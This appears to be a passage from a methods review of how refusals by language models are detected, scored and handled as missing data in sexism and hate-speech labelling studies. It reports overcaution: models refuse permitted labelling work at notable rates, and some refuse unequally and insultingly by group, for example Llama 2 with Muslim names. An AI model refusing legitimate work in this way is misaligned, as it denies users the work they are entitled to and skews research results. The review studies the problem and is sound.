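Researchers often use personas to test whether a model's labels depend on whose view it takes. If refusal rates differ between personas, the rule for scoring refusals can create a difference in the labels where none exists. Suppose a model refuses at the average rates of 14.67% under the Black persona and 4.32% under the man persona, and under both it rates half of the texts it does label as offensive. If refusals count as "offensive", the model will appear to find more texts offensive under the Black persona.

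| Rule | Black persona, "offensive" | Man persona, "offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal counts as "offensive" | 57.3% | 52.2% |
| Refusal counts as "not offensive" | 42.7% | 47.8% |
| Drop | 50.0% | 50.0% |

One rule makes the Black persona seem more easily offended and the other makes it seem less so, by about five percentage points each way. Dropping the refusals gives the right result here only because the example assumes the model labels both sets of texts alike.

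Five points is as large as many real persona effects. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), giving models different political personas barely changed their accuracy at detecting hate speech, and often moved the share of texts they labelled as hate speech by only a few points. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that political personas had modest effects on hate-speech detection in the newer Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, compared with the effects of model size and the group under attack. A small gap in refusals could easily hide an effect of this size or be mistaken for one.

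### The kind of question also matters

Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, show how much refusals can depend on the form of the question. In August 2024 they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2 how society views groups such as women, gay men and nonbinary people. The models had to rate each group on a trait from 1 to 5, choose the most fitting trait from a list, or suggest traits without being given a list.

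Llama 2 refused to choose from the list so often that the researchers left it out of that task, although it gave enough ratings to include. Gemini had trouble with the ratings instead and needed different prompts and extra runs. The models generally refused to use negative traits, such as "cold", so the researchers offered them only positive ones. Sexism labelling can't avoid a negative label, but the label describes a post rather than a group of people, so models may be less likely to refuse.

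In Ostrow and Lopez's pilot tests, Gemini refused about a third of all prompts until they turned off its adjustable safety settings. Many of these refusals probably came from the safety filters. Anyone who reports refusal rates for a model with such settings should also report the settings, because two papers could otherwise give very different rates for the same model without explaining why.

### Are refusals still common in sexism labelling?

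For widely used commercial models labelling text, refusals now appear to be rare. The best evidence on sexism itself comes from *Beyond Binary Classification*, which tested models on 828 Spanish videos. It counts refusals together with malformed replies, so each rate is a ceiling on the refusals, unless a model declined inside a correctly formatted reply. These are the rates for the yes-or-no question:

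| Model | Invalid, TikTok and BitChute | Invalid, YouTube Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 2% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18% | 35% |

The commercial models kept these low rates whether they saw only the transcript or the images as well. Qwen2.5-32B's higher rate probably reflects formatting failures, because the video test required an answer and a justification in JSON, and the same model refused none of the offensiveness requests from Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues.

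The accuracy figures for this model also look wrong. The paper's definition of accuracy counts invalid answers as errors, so if 35% of the answers were invalid, accuracy on the YouTube videos could not exceed 65%. The published figure is 73.84%, identical to the accuracy on valid answers alone, so the YouTube results seem to follow the drop rule.

Small Llama models remain less reliable. Besides the 5% to 7% for Llama-3-8B, in 2025 Muti and colleagues got no usable answer from Llama 3.1 for 13% of their English posts, though formatting mistakes may explain some of these. Gemma2-9B is a risk mainly when the prompt assigns a persona or allows open answers. Llama 2 usually refused in some labelling tests, but few researchers have a reason to use it now.

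GPT-5 is the most important exception, because it is much more capable than any of these models. It refused 22% of the posts in the hate speech test by Sun and colleagues, though far fewer when they framed the task differently. The rate for sexist text without images could be much lower. Still, the result shows that newer and better models have not all stopped refusing to label offensive material.

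Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, compared how well models with more and less safety training classify hate speech. The more heavily trained models had a "strict" accuracy of 69.0%, against 64.1% for the others, and political personas influenced them less. The abstract doesn't define "strict" or give a refusal rate. If strict accuracy counts refusals as errors, the more heavily trained models did better even with any refusals counted against them. Otherwise, the comparison may not tell us much about refusals.

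The size of the gap is also uncertain. In the first version of the paper, from 2025, Selvaganapathy and Nasim put the safety-trained models at 78.7%, almost ten points higher than in the published version, and the others at the same 64.1%. In the published version, they also caution that the models differ in how companies deploy them as well as in their safety training, so the five-point lead can't be credited to safety training alone.

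No published study appears to report how often the newest commercial models refuse to label text as sexist. Researchers who use these models will have to measure the refusal rate themselves, and one run may not be enough. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) sent image-editing requests to a GPT model and a Gemini model five times each under identical conditions. Gemini refused less often and was fairly consistent, while GPT sometimes refused a request on one run and carried it out on another. If labelling requests behave the same way, a model may refuse to label a post in one run and label it in the next.

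## How are refusals detected, and what do the detectors miss?

To measure a refusal rate, researchers have to pick out the refusals from thousands of replies. Most use a list of phrases, a classifier trained for the job, or another language model as a judge. These methods can give very different results.

In *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, Leidinger and Rogers (2024) had seven open models complete questions such as "Why are older women", covering 171 social groups, with and without an added safety instruction. They counted refusals in the same replies twice, once with a phrase list and once with a general-purpose text classifier that had no special training on refusals.

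| Model | Safety instruction | Refusals, phrase list | Refusals, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | No | 71.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | Yes | 98.7% | 51.3% |
| Mistral 7B | No | 62.0% | 36.7% |
| Falcon 7B | No | 0% | 29.4% |

The safety instruction made Llama 2 refuse much more often according to the phrase list, but less often according to the classifier. The replies were at most 20 tokens long, which may have been too little text for the classifier, and the models are now old. Still, anyone who saw only one detector's results would have had no reason to doubt them.

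Refusals are easier to detect in a labelling test, because the researcher knows the acceptable answers in advance. A script can accept every reply that consists only of "1" or "0" and pass the rest to a refusal detector, so the detector can't mistake a bare label for a refusal. Searching for a digit anywhere in the reply is riskier, since a refusal such as "I can't rate this as 1 or 0" contains both.

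### Matching phrases

Phrase matching takes three steps. The researcher reads a sample of replies, lists the wording that refusals have in common, and has a script flag every reply that contains a listed phrase. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* built a separate list for each model from its most frequent replies. These are some of the entries:

| Model | Phrases that mark a refusal |
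|---|---|
| GPT-4o | "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that" |
| Llama 3.1 70B | "I can't help with that"; "I can't fulfill that request" |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | "I cannot fulfill your request"; "I can't create a statement like that" |

Long phrases like these rarely match a valid answer, but they miss any refusal with different wording. The entry about creating a statement would not match "I can't classify this post", and even a curly apostrophe in place of a straight one can prevent a match. Shorter phrases match more refusals but also more valid answers. For example, "I cannot" matches "I cannot see anything sexist here", which is a clear "not sexist" label. A valid answer may also match because it quotes a post that contains "I'm sorry" or "I can't".

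Some researchers use phrase matching only for easy cases. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) counts a short reply containing "can't help" as a refusal, but sends a reply that combines refusal wording with 200 or more characters of content to a model judge. This works for requests to write something, where a real answer is long. In a labelling test, real answers are short too, so the method would count "I can't help but say yes" as a refusal.

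Phrase lists also go out of date. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026 the figure was 0% to 4%, so a list built around "I'm sorry" would now miss nearly all of these companies' refusals. Most refusals still include a direct statement such as "I can't", but about 10% do not, rising to 34% for Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode. Those replies use wording like "I don't feel comfortable", or leave the reader to infer the refusal.

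An up-to-date keyword list can still do well on a narrow task. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) used a script that matched keywords and text patterns to code replies from six recent models about restricted books. Hand coding of a random 10% of the replies agreed with the script 94% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). These figures also cover warnings, hedging and tone, so agreement on refusals alone could be higher or lower.

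### Training a classifier

A trained classifier learns from examples of refusals and answers instead of using a fixed list. The best-known open one is WildGuard (Rao, Han and colleagues, *WILDGUARD*, 2024), which handles several safety tasks. It takes the user's request and the model's reply, and classifies whether the reply is a refusal.

To make the training data, the researchers told several language models to both refuse and comply with each request in a large set of harmful and harmless ones. GPT-4 then checked whether each reply refused or complied as instructed. Its refusal labels matched the majority vote of human annotators on 95% of a 500-item sample. An early version of the classifier often misclassified answers that came with caveats or warnings, so the researchers had GPT-4 write more answers of that kind. The final training set has 37,976 pairs of requests and replies.

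Rao and colleagues compared WildGuard with other detectors on replies to the XSTest questions, many of which are harmless but look dangerous. In detecting refusals, a keyword list had an F1 of 71.0, WildGuard 92.8 and GPT-4 98.1. GPT-4's score is somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several prompts and kept the best one. People also sometimes disagree on what counts as a refusal. On a separate test of 1,725 pairs, three human annotators agreed on refusals with a kappa of 0.72.

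WildGuard was trained on conversations in which people ask for information or text. Few of the replies would have been a label with a comment, such as "0, although the wording is crude", so WildGuard's score on XSTest may not predict how well it detects refusals on a sexism test.

The training examples matter even more for partial refusals. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues trained a classifier to find "soft moderation", which includes evasive answers, heavy disclaimers and changes of topic. They collected 100 ChatGPT replies to each of 102 unsafe prompts and 102 safe ones. They used the replies to unsafe prompts as moderated examples and the replies to safe prompts as unmoderated ones, then added more unsafe material from other datasets.

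The classifier was right on 98.7% of its test examples, but it could have achieved much of that accuracy by recognising sensitive topics. If the data were split at random, replies to the same prompts also appeared in both the training and test sets. In the study's main dataset of more than 700,000 replies, the classifier flagged 53.9% as softly moderated, while Gemini and GPT models acting as judges flagged 15.7% and 16.7%.

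Topic can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier flagged only 13% of the replies from WizardLM, a model without safety training that received the same kinds of prompts. Two people also checked over 12,000 classifications and found the classifier right in 91% of cases. But the classifier flagged one reply that the judges did not, which begins by strongly disagreeing with the claim that gay people are a burden on society. A model that replied this way to a sexist post would be giving its opinion of the post, and perhaps a label too.

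### Asking another model to judge

To use a model judge, a researcher gives another language model a definition of refusal and each reply, usually with the original request, and asks for a one-word verdict. The researcher can tailor the definition to the task. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* had models edit social media posts and told its judge not to count a reply as a refusal if the reply could itself be a post, however much it moralised. In a sexism test, the judge could similarly check whether the reply states that the post is sexist or not sexist.

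That study asked the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, twice about each reply and counted a refusal if either answer was "yes". The study found this more reliable than keywords but gives no figure for agreement with human coders. Asking twice catches more refusals but also raises more false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are refusals, and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the valid answers. Asked once, it flags 90 refusals and 99 valid answers. If its errors were independent, asking twice would flag 99 refusals and 197 valid answers, so two thirds of the flagged replies would be valid answers. In practice the same model will often repeat its errors, so the second question adds fewer refusals and fewer false alarms than this example suggests.

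#### How well do judges agree with people?

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* used phrase lists to detect refusals, then had each model judge its own replies that the lists didn't catch. Two annotators from outside the research team coded 500 pairs of prompts and replies as refusal, partial refusal or compliance. They agreed with each other on 95.8% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.84. The combined detector agreed with one annotator on 91.8% and with the other on 92.4%.

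Those figures look better than they are, because about 87% of the replies were full refusals. A detector that called everything a refusal would have scored nearly as well. F1 was 98% for full refusals but only about 54% for partial ones. The published scores make it possible to work out what happened, using the first annotator's labels:

| Annotator's label | Detector: refusal | Detector: partial refusal | Detector: compliance |
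|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (433) | 420 | 5 | 8 |
| Partial refusal (48) | 1 | 20 | 27 |
| Compliance (19) | 0 | 0 | 19 |

The detector misclassified more than half of the partial refusals as ordinary compliance. The paper describes the opposite error, compliance mistaken for partial refusal, but its scores don't fit that description. The annotators had trouble with partial refusals too, agreeing on only 49% of them. Missing a partial refusal does little harm in a sexism test if the reply contains a label, since the researcher can still score it, but it matters more to someone measuring how often a model objects.

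Li and colleagues had better results with a detailed codebook. Two of them coded 100 replies and agreed completely on whether each one complied and on the reason it gave for refusing (kappa 1.0 for both). For finer features such as apologies, the average kappa was 0.953. They had refined the codebook together over three rounds, so outsiders using it would probably agree less. GPT-5.5, given the same codebook and 25 worked examples, matched the final human labels for compliance on 95 of the 100 replies (kappa 0.857). Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well (kappa 0.848).

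All of these checks used harmful or sensitive requests, for which refusals are common. A sexism test may have one refusal in a hundred replies, so coders would learn almost nothing about the detector from a random sample of 100. They should check some replies that the detector flagged and some that it didn't, drawing more heavily on replies without a clean label.

#### When the judge fails

A judge can itself refuse, as happened for about 0.5% of replies in the study by Li and colleagues. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tried to use Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide which of two replies to a sensitive statement was more restricted, but Gemini's programming interface (API) blocked every attempt on safety grounds. The study used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, and neither agreed well with the human annotators on this question, with kappas between 0.04 and 0.24. Comparing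 degrees of restriction is harder than spotting a refusal, so these low figures don't show that judges are unreliable in general.

The main purpose of that study was to compare the API with the ordinary web chat, using 100 statements on each. With GPT-4o as the judge, the web versions of Gemini and ChatGPT both had a moderation rate of 18%, compared with 9% for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT through the API. I would not put much weight on the exact sizes of these gaps, because the judge agreed poorly with people and the ChatGPT gap is about five statements. Still, a researcher who tests a labelling prompt in the chat window can't assume that the API will refuse equally often.

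A judge can also fail without the final numbers revealing it. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested refusals on biology prompts using three judges. One labelled 58.1% of the replies "non-responsive", a category that normally counted as refusal, while the other two gave that label to 17.3% and 10.5% of the same replies. When the researchers read the affected replies, they found long technical answers. If they had used only that judge, they might have reported that the models were very cautious.

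### Replies that don't fit the categories

Even a detector that works as intended needs a rule for awkward replies, and published rules conflict. The replies in this table are invented:

| Reply | What a detector may do with it |
|---|---|
| "1. I can't endorse this kind of language." | A phrase list that includes "I can't" flags it, though the label is clear |
| "I'd need to see the rest of the thread." | A phrase list probably misses it, and a judge may call it a refusal or an evasive answer |
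| "Yes and no. It depends on the tone." | A script that looks for "yes" records "sexist", though the reply contains both labels |
| (empty) | A judge may count it as a refusal, or a script may record a formatting error |
| (error code from the provider) | The reply may never reach the detector |

The judge in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rates refusals from 1 to 5 and picks the highest level clearly present. Level 2 covers hedging and limited compliance, so a correct label with enough hedging would count as a soft refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a vague reply with no substance as a refusal, but classes a reply that asks the user for the text to classify as "ambiguous". In a sexism test, that reply may mean that the researcher's script failed to insert the post.

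### Empty replies and blocked requests

An empty reply can be a refusal or a technical failure, and the text alone doesn't show which. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they can use up their token limit before reaching a label. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) encountered this problem with DeepSeek V4 Flash, so it raised the model's limit and retried the empty replies. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* instead instructed its judge to count empty or garbled output as a refusal. Its highest refusal rate, 8.9% for the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, may therefore include some failed replies.

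Li and colleagues recorded a provider filter block when the API returned an empty body or a finish reason (a code that states why the output stopped) that mentioned safety. Filters stopped 9.5% of their harmful requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro and to Grok 4.20, 3% of those to Claude Opus 4.6, and none to the open models. In *RefusalBench*, most refusals by Anthropic's models came back marked as filtered content, so the judges never saw them. A study that saves only the text of each reply loses this information, so it needs to save the finish reason and any error message too.

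Blocks are less common in labelling, but they aren't random. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) used Gemini to label videos, and the safety filter blocked about 1.1% of them. Among videos found through keyword searches, the rate was about 4.8% for nudity, 2.6% for sexually suggestive content, and close to zero for gambling and drugs. These category rates are based on only 23 blocked videos, but if the pattern holds, a sexism test would lose sexualised posts more often than others and underestimate how common they are.

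### Reading the label from the probabilities

Some researchers avoid written replies. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every possible token a probability. With an open model, a researcher can look up the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token of the reply and use the more probable word as the label. This always produces a label, so coverage is 100%.

Comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" produces a label even when the model would have refused. Suppose the probabilities for the first word of the reply are 0.90 for "I", 0.06 for "Yes", 0.02 for "No" and 0.02 for everything else. A written reply would most likely begin with "I", perhaps as the start of "I can't help with that". The comparison leaves out "I" and records "Yes" with an apparent confidence of 75% (0.06 / 0.08), even though "Yes" and "No" together had only an 8% chance.

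A researcher can partly fix this by also reporting the combined probability of the allowed labels. A low total can signal a refusal but doesn't prove one, since "I think this is sexist" begins with the same token as a refusal that starts with "I". To tell them apart, the researcher has to let the model write the reply and then run one of the detectors on it.

Bias tests that compare probabilities also miss refusals. Leidinger and Rogers point out that CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two widely used tests of stereotyping, compare the probabilities that a model gives to paired sentences. A model that would refuse to discuss the stereotype still gets a score.

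A milder way to constrain a model is to write the start of its reply. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* began each reply from its Llama, Gemma and Ministral models with "Final post:", and the models still refused to improve 0.6% to 1.9% of the posts they were given. Those refusals were visible because the models could keep writing after the prefilled words.

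## What is lost when refusals are left out or read as harmless?

Once researchers have found the refusals, the easiest thing to do is delete them. Whether that distorts the results depends on why the answers are missing. Statisticians faced the same question in surveys and medical studies long before language models existed, and many use a classification that Donald Rubin published in 1976. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook introduction, explains it with a weighing scale that sometimes gives no reading. The last column of the table applies the same cases to a sexism test:

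| Case | Weighing scale | Sexism test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | The battery runs out | The connection fails for 5% of posts, whatever they contain |
| Missing at random | The scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and someone recorded the surface | The model refuses more posts that contain slurs, and the researcher knows which posts contain them |
| Missing not at random | The scale fails more often on heavy objects | The model refuses more of the posts that it would have labelled "sexist", and nothing the researcher recorded explains why |

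"Missing at random" is a confusing name, because the gaps are random only within each recorded group, such as posts with slurs. If answers are missing completely at random, dropping them makes the scores less precise but doesn't raise or lower them on average. In the other two cases, dropping answers often makes the scores systematically too high or too low.

The comparison with a scale is imperfect because an object has a weight even when the scale fails, while a refused post may have no hidden label. The missing answer is the label the model would have given if it had answered, and nobody can observe that for a post the model refuses every time.

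### Refusals on offensive text are rarely random

GPT-5's refusals in the hate speech test by Sun and colleagues were clearly not random, because they depended heavily on whether a post contained hateful material. Llama2-13B's failures in the tests by Dönmez and colleagues were closer to random. It failed to label offensive and harmless posts almost equally often, but it failed more often on posts with swear words.

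Sensitive topics can also lead models to refuse, even when the text contains no abuse. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 models pairs of passages from a COVID-19 research collection and asked which passage was more relevant to a topic. A Claude Sonnet model refused 24.7% of these requests and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, while the other 23 models refused none. The researchers warned that the missing verdicts are "not missing at random", and that a script that counts refusals as formatting errors will report a formatting problem that doesn't exist.

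Deleting refusals can also lose a lot of data when refusals are rare. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) gave a Llama model a personality questionnaire 15 times, and only 37 of the 1,500 answers were refusals. But the study discarded any questionnaire in which a personality factor had fewer than 14 valid answers out of 16. This left 10 of the 15 questionnaires, so a 2.5% refusal rate led to the loss of a third of the data. A sexism study could lose data the same way if it kept only the posts that every model had labelled, or only the users whose posts all had labels.

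### Correcting for refusals that recorded features explain

If the researcher knows which kinds of post the model refuses, a simple correction can work. In the earlier example of 100 explicitly and 100 subtly sexist posts, dropping the 40 explicit posts that the model refused lowered its recall from 77.5% to 73.1%. If the researcher has recorded which posts are explicit, averaging the recall for each kind (95% and 60%) gives 77.5% again.

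This correction works only if the 40 refused posts resemble the explicit posts that the model answered. If they were harder, and the model would have caught only 30 of them, its true recall would be 73.5% (147 of 200). The correction would still give 77.5%, because it uses only the answered posts, and the uncorrected figure of 73.1% happens to be closer. The researcher can't tell from the answered posts whether the refused ones were harder.

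Medical researchers have a similar problem with scans that nobody can interpret. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) describes a version of Rubin's classification for these results. They may occur at random, depend only on whether the patient has the disease, or also depend on what the test would have shown. If refusals depend only on whether a post is sexist, dropping them leaves recall unchanged on average, because recall is calculated only from sexist posts. Precision and accuracy still change, because the proportion of sexist posts changes.

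The review also separates uninterpretable results from intermediate ones, which fall between clearly positive and clearly negative. An unexplained refusal is more like an uninterpretable result, while "it depends on the tone" is more like an intermediate one. Dropping intermediate results can make a test look too accurate because only the clear cases remain. A sexism test that drops every reply asking for more context may overstate accuracy for the same reason.

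#### When the labels feed into another analysis

Social scientists often want to compare groups of posts rather than score the model. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* explains when dropping incomplete cases distorts such comparisons. In logistic regression, which compares odds, dropping them does not distort the comparison if missingness depends only on the outcome, but it generally does if missingness depends on both the outcome and the group.

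Suppose two forums have 1,000 posts each, of which 300 on the first and 200 on the second are sexist. On both forums, a model refuses 32% of the sexist posts and 8% of the others, and labels the rest correctly. Dropping the refusals lowers the apparent share of sexist posts from 30% to 24.1% on the first forum and from 20% to 15.6% on the second. Both shares are now too low, but the odds ratio between the forums is still correct at 1.71. If the model instead refuses half of the sexist posts on the first forum because they contain more slurs, the odds ratio falls to 1.26, and much of the difference between the forums disappears.

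### What no correction can recover

*Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a binary index test* (Juljugin, Stahlmann and Zapf, 2026) measured how much error different ways of handling missing results can cause. The study simulated a yes-or-no medical test under 729 combinations of conditions, with 1,000 datasets for each. The conditions included the test's accuracy, how common the disease was, and whether 10%, 30% or 50% of the results were missing.

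Dropping the missing results gave estimates that were right on average only when the results were missing completely at random. When recorded variables explained the gaps, multiple imputation was nearly unbiased. This method fills each gap several times with plausible values predicted from the rest of the data. When the gaps depended on the missing result itself, all seven methods were substantially biased. The bias was fairly small with 10% of results missing and grew as more went missing.

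Every method except one underestimated sensitivity, the medical term for recall, and overestimated specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative. A sexism test would show the same pattern if a model mainly refused posts that it would otherwise have labelled "sexist". The model would lose true positives, which lowers recall, and false positives, which makes it look less prone to over-flagging. The exception was the "worst case" method, which counts every missing result as wrong, as the refusal-as-error rule does with refusals. Juljugin and colleagues regard it as a way to find a lower bound, not a good estimate.

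People have already labelled every post in a sexism test set, so if refusals depend only on whether a post is sexist, the researcher can see this and correct for it. Many real applications lack these labels. When the same model labels a million new posts, nobody knows which are sexist, so the refusals depend on something the researcher can't see, and the same correction may be impossible.

Stahlmann and colleagues point out that researchers cannot tell from the data alone why results are missing. Researchers have to find out how the gaps arose, for instance by having people read a sample of the refused posts, and report how many results are missing. Medicine has a reporting guideline for this, but according to studies cited in the review, only about a third of diagnostic studies report inconclusive results adequately. *GYROval*, the test of cultural values, does better by counting missing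 replies separately for each model and experimental condition before averaging.

### Unequal refusals between groups

Sometimes the refusals are the result that matters. If a model helps one group of people but refuses to help another, a researcher who deletes the refusals loses the evidence of that difference.

Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) raised this concern about Meta's Llama 2 models in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*. They asked the models to complete harmless sentences, such as "[NAME] got into the plane to", with different names. The three model sizes refused 22%, 27% and 40% of the prompts with Muslim names, compared with 2%, 4% and 26% with White American names. Llama 2 refused unusually often, so these rates don't describe current models, but the gap between names had nothing to do with what the user wanted.

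Some of the refusals were also insulting. When the prompt was about an activity Mohammed had signed his children up for, the largest model declined to suggest anything "that may promote harmful or violent behavior". For John, it suggested an art class. Chehbouni and colleagues called such replies harmful refusals and counted them separately from the rates above. They ran a toxicity classifier on all the outputs, and it rated none of them toxic, probably because the refusals were so polite.

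*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* found that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B refused at different rates for different groups. Its prompts asked for harmful text about a group, so a refusal was the right response, and groups with lower refusal rates were less protected. Among religious groups, all the models refused most often for Jews and Muslims and least often for Taoists. Mexicans were always among the three nationalities with the most refusals, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among those with the fewest. The gender gap was less consistent, since GPT-4o showed no statistically significant difference.

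The study also combined identities, which matters because the EDOS definition of sexism includes abuse directed at women for their gender together with their race or religion. When a frequently refused nationality or religion was combined with "women", the refusal rate was usually between the rates for each alone. If labelling requests follow the same pattern, dropping refusals would remove a larger share of posts about Muslim women than of posts about women in general. The overall score would then barely reflect how well the model recognises that kind of abuse.

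### Putting the refusals back

Researchers could keep the refusals and score them like any other reply. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues tested whether this reveals unequal treatment. They asked small versions of three open models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, about Americans and North Koreans with current or past mental health conditions.

The study has two datasets, each with 360 responses from three models to 60 prompts in two versions. In one, the models rated how they would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person, and explained the rating. In the other, they recommended what to do in areas such as housing assistance and caregiving.

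Only Llama 3.1 refused, and it refused North Korean prompts much more often:

| Dataset | North Korean prompts refused | American prompts refused | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How would you feel? | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 (1.52–3.31) |
| What should be done? | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 (1.51–2.07) |

The original search pattern missed twenty of Llama's refusals because they contained "can't" with a curly apostrophe, and the pattern looked only for a straight one. All twenty were replies to North Korean prompts. Without a correction, the script would have treated them as ordinary answers and counted 38 refusals for North Koreans instead of 58, which would have lowered the ratio from 1.76 to 1.15.

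#### Seven instruments, none of which found the gap

Kashif and colleagues scored the responses with seven automatic instruments. Bias-Lexicon and HurtLex are word lists, and toxic-bert is a classifier trained on toxic comments. The other four are language models acting as judges (Llama 3.1, Mistral and two sizes of Gemma 3). The table shows how much more bias four of the seven instruments measured in replies about North Koreans than in replies about Americans. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

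| Instrument | Feelings, refusals deleted | Feelings, refusals included | Actions, refusals deleted | Actions, refusals included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | undefined | undefined |
| HurtLex | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |

For Bias-Lexicon and the two judges, including the refusals makes the models look less biased against North Koreans, the group they refused more often. The refusals add 43 replies to the North Korean total and only 20 to the American one, and nearly all of them are scored "unbiased". The Mistral judge's ratios imply that it flagged 34 of the 137 answers about North Koreans (24.8%) and 8 of the 160 about Americans (5%), a ratio of 4.96. It flagged only one refusal, of a prompt about Americans, so including the refusals changes the rates to 34 and 9 out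 of 180, and the ratio falls to 3.78.

Counting refusals as "not sexist" can have the same effect in a sexism test. If a model refuses more posts about one group of women, that group will appear to receive less abuse.

HurtLex seemed to be the exception because its ratio rose when the refusals were included, but the rise came from a false match. Its software splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on its list of hurtful words, so every refusal counted as a match. Short refusals got high scores because HurtLex adjusts for length. With "can" removed from the list, the ratios with refusals included are 0.77 and 0.97. A researcher who looked only at the totals could have concluded that HurtLex had detected discrimination.

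The remaining instruments did not help. Toxic-bert flagged no refusals, and the two Gemma judges flagged most replies of every kind. The Llama judge flagged 17 of the 154 refusals, and in 10 of those cases its explanation identified the refusal itself as the harm. But it used the same reasoning for refusals of American prompts. Each instrument scores one reply at a time, so even a perfect judge could not show which group the model refuses more often without a count of refusals in both groups.

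#### What the study recommends, and how far it reaches

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias scores for the answered prompts, with a separate category for replies that begin with a disclaimer and then answer. In the dataset about feelings, 28 of the 160 answers about Americans began with a disclaimer about being an AI, compared with 8 of the 137 about North Koreans. Counting these answers as refusals would have partly hidden the gap in refusal rates, because they were more common for Americans, the group Llama refused less often.

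All the refusals came from one model with 8 billion parameters, so the study can't show how common the problem is or whether the largest models have it. North Korea is also an awkward test case, since Llama may have refused because of international sanctions rather than nationality. The check for missed refusals used a search for other typical phrases rather than a random sample, and one person did the hand coding. These limits don't affect the argument about the instruments, because a score computed from one reply at a time would miss a difference in refusal rates whatever its cause.

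### Why a refusal can be "hateful" in one test and "safe" in another

In their meme study, Selvanayagam and Kurti counted a refusal as the label "hateful". Safety tools can instead label a refusal as safe. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) present a small model that checks conversations with other language models for harmful content. It detects refusals in a separate task and marks any refusal it finds as safe, whatever its safety classifier decided. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Silenced Biases* that question-and-answer fairness tests likewise treat refusals as fair answers, which makes models look fairer than they are.

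These readings are compatible because one label describes the post and the other describes the reply. Suppose a researcher asks a model to classify a violently sexist post, and the model replies, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." The post is sexist and the reply is harmless. GLiGuard has separate tasks for the prompt and the reply, so it can record both.

| Kind of test | What receives the label | How a refusal may count |
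|---|---|---|
| Sexism test with the refusal-as-sexist rule | The post | Sexist |
| Safety check on a model's output | The reply | Safe |
| Fairness test | The model's treatment of groups | Fair |
| Test for false refusals | The model's response to a legitimate request | Failure |

Problems start when someone uses a label for one of these things as a label for another. For example, a researcher might run the model's replies through a safety tool and treat "safe" as "not sexist". Refusals that the tool rated safe would then count as "not sexist", even though no one had decided to score them that way.

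The label "safe" can be wrong even when it describes only the reply. Under GLiGuard's rule, the refusal that connected Mohammed's children with violence would count as safe if the tool classified it as a refusal. Zaratiana and colleagues tested how some of their other rules changed the results, but not this one, so we don't know how often it labels a reply safe that a person would find offensive.

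## How can refusals be scored as an outcome of their own?

A researcher can avoid turning refusals into labels by giving them their own column. These are the results of the invented test of 1,000 posts, in which the model refused 140:

| True label | Labelled "sexist" | Labelled "not sexist" | Refused | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist | 136 | 34 | 80 | 250 | 68% |
| Not sexist | 69 | 621 | 60 | 750 | 92% |
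| All posts | 205 | 655 | 140 | 1,000 | 86% |

Readers can use these counts to work out the scores under any of the fixed rules, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one rule for everyone. The table also gives coverage for each class. The model labelled 92% of the harmless posts but only 68% of the sexist ones, a gap that the overall figure of 86% doesn't show.

Two models can have nearly the same refusal rate and still refuse very different mixes of inputs. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a biosecurity study, language models screened 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 94 of the 200, made up of 57 toxin stand-ins and 37 harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 89, made up of 71 toxin stand-ins and 18 harmless sequences. The study leaves refused sequences out of its detection rates, so Opus's toxin detection rate is based on only the 29 toxin stand-ins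 it did not refuse.

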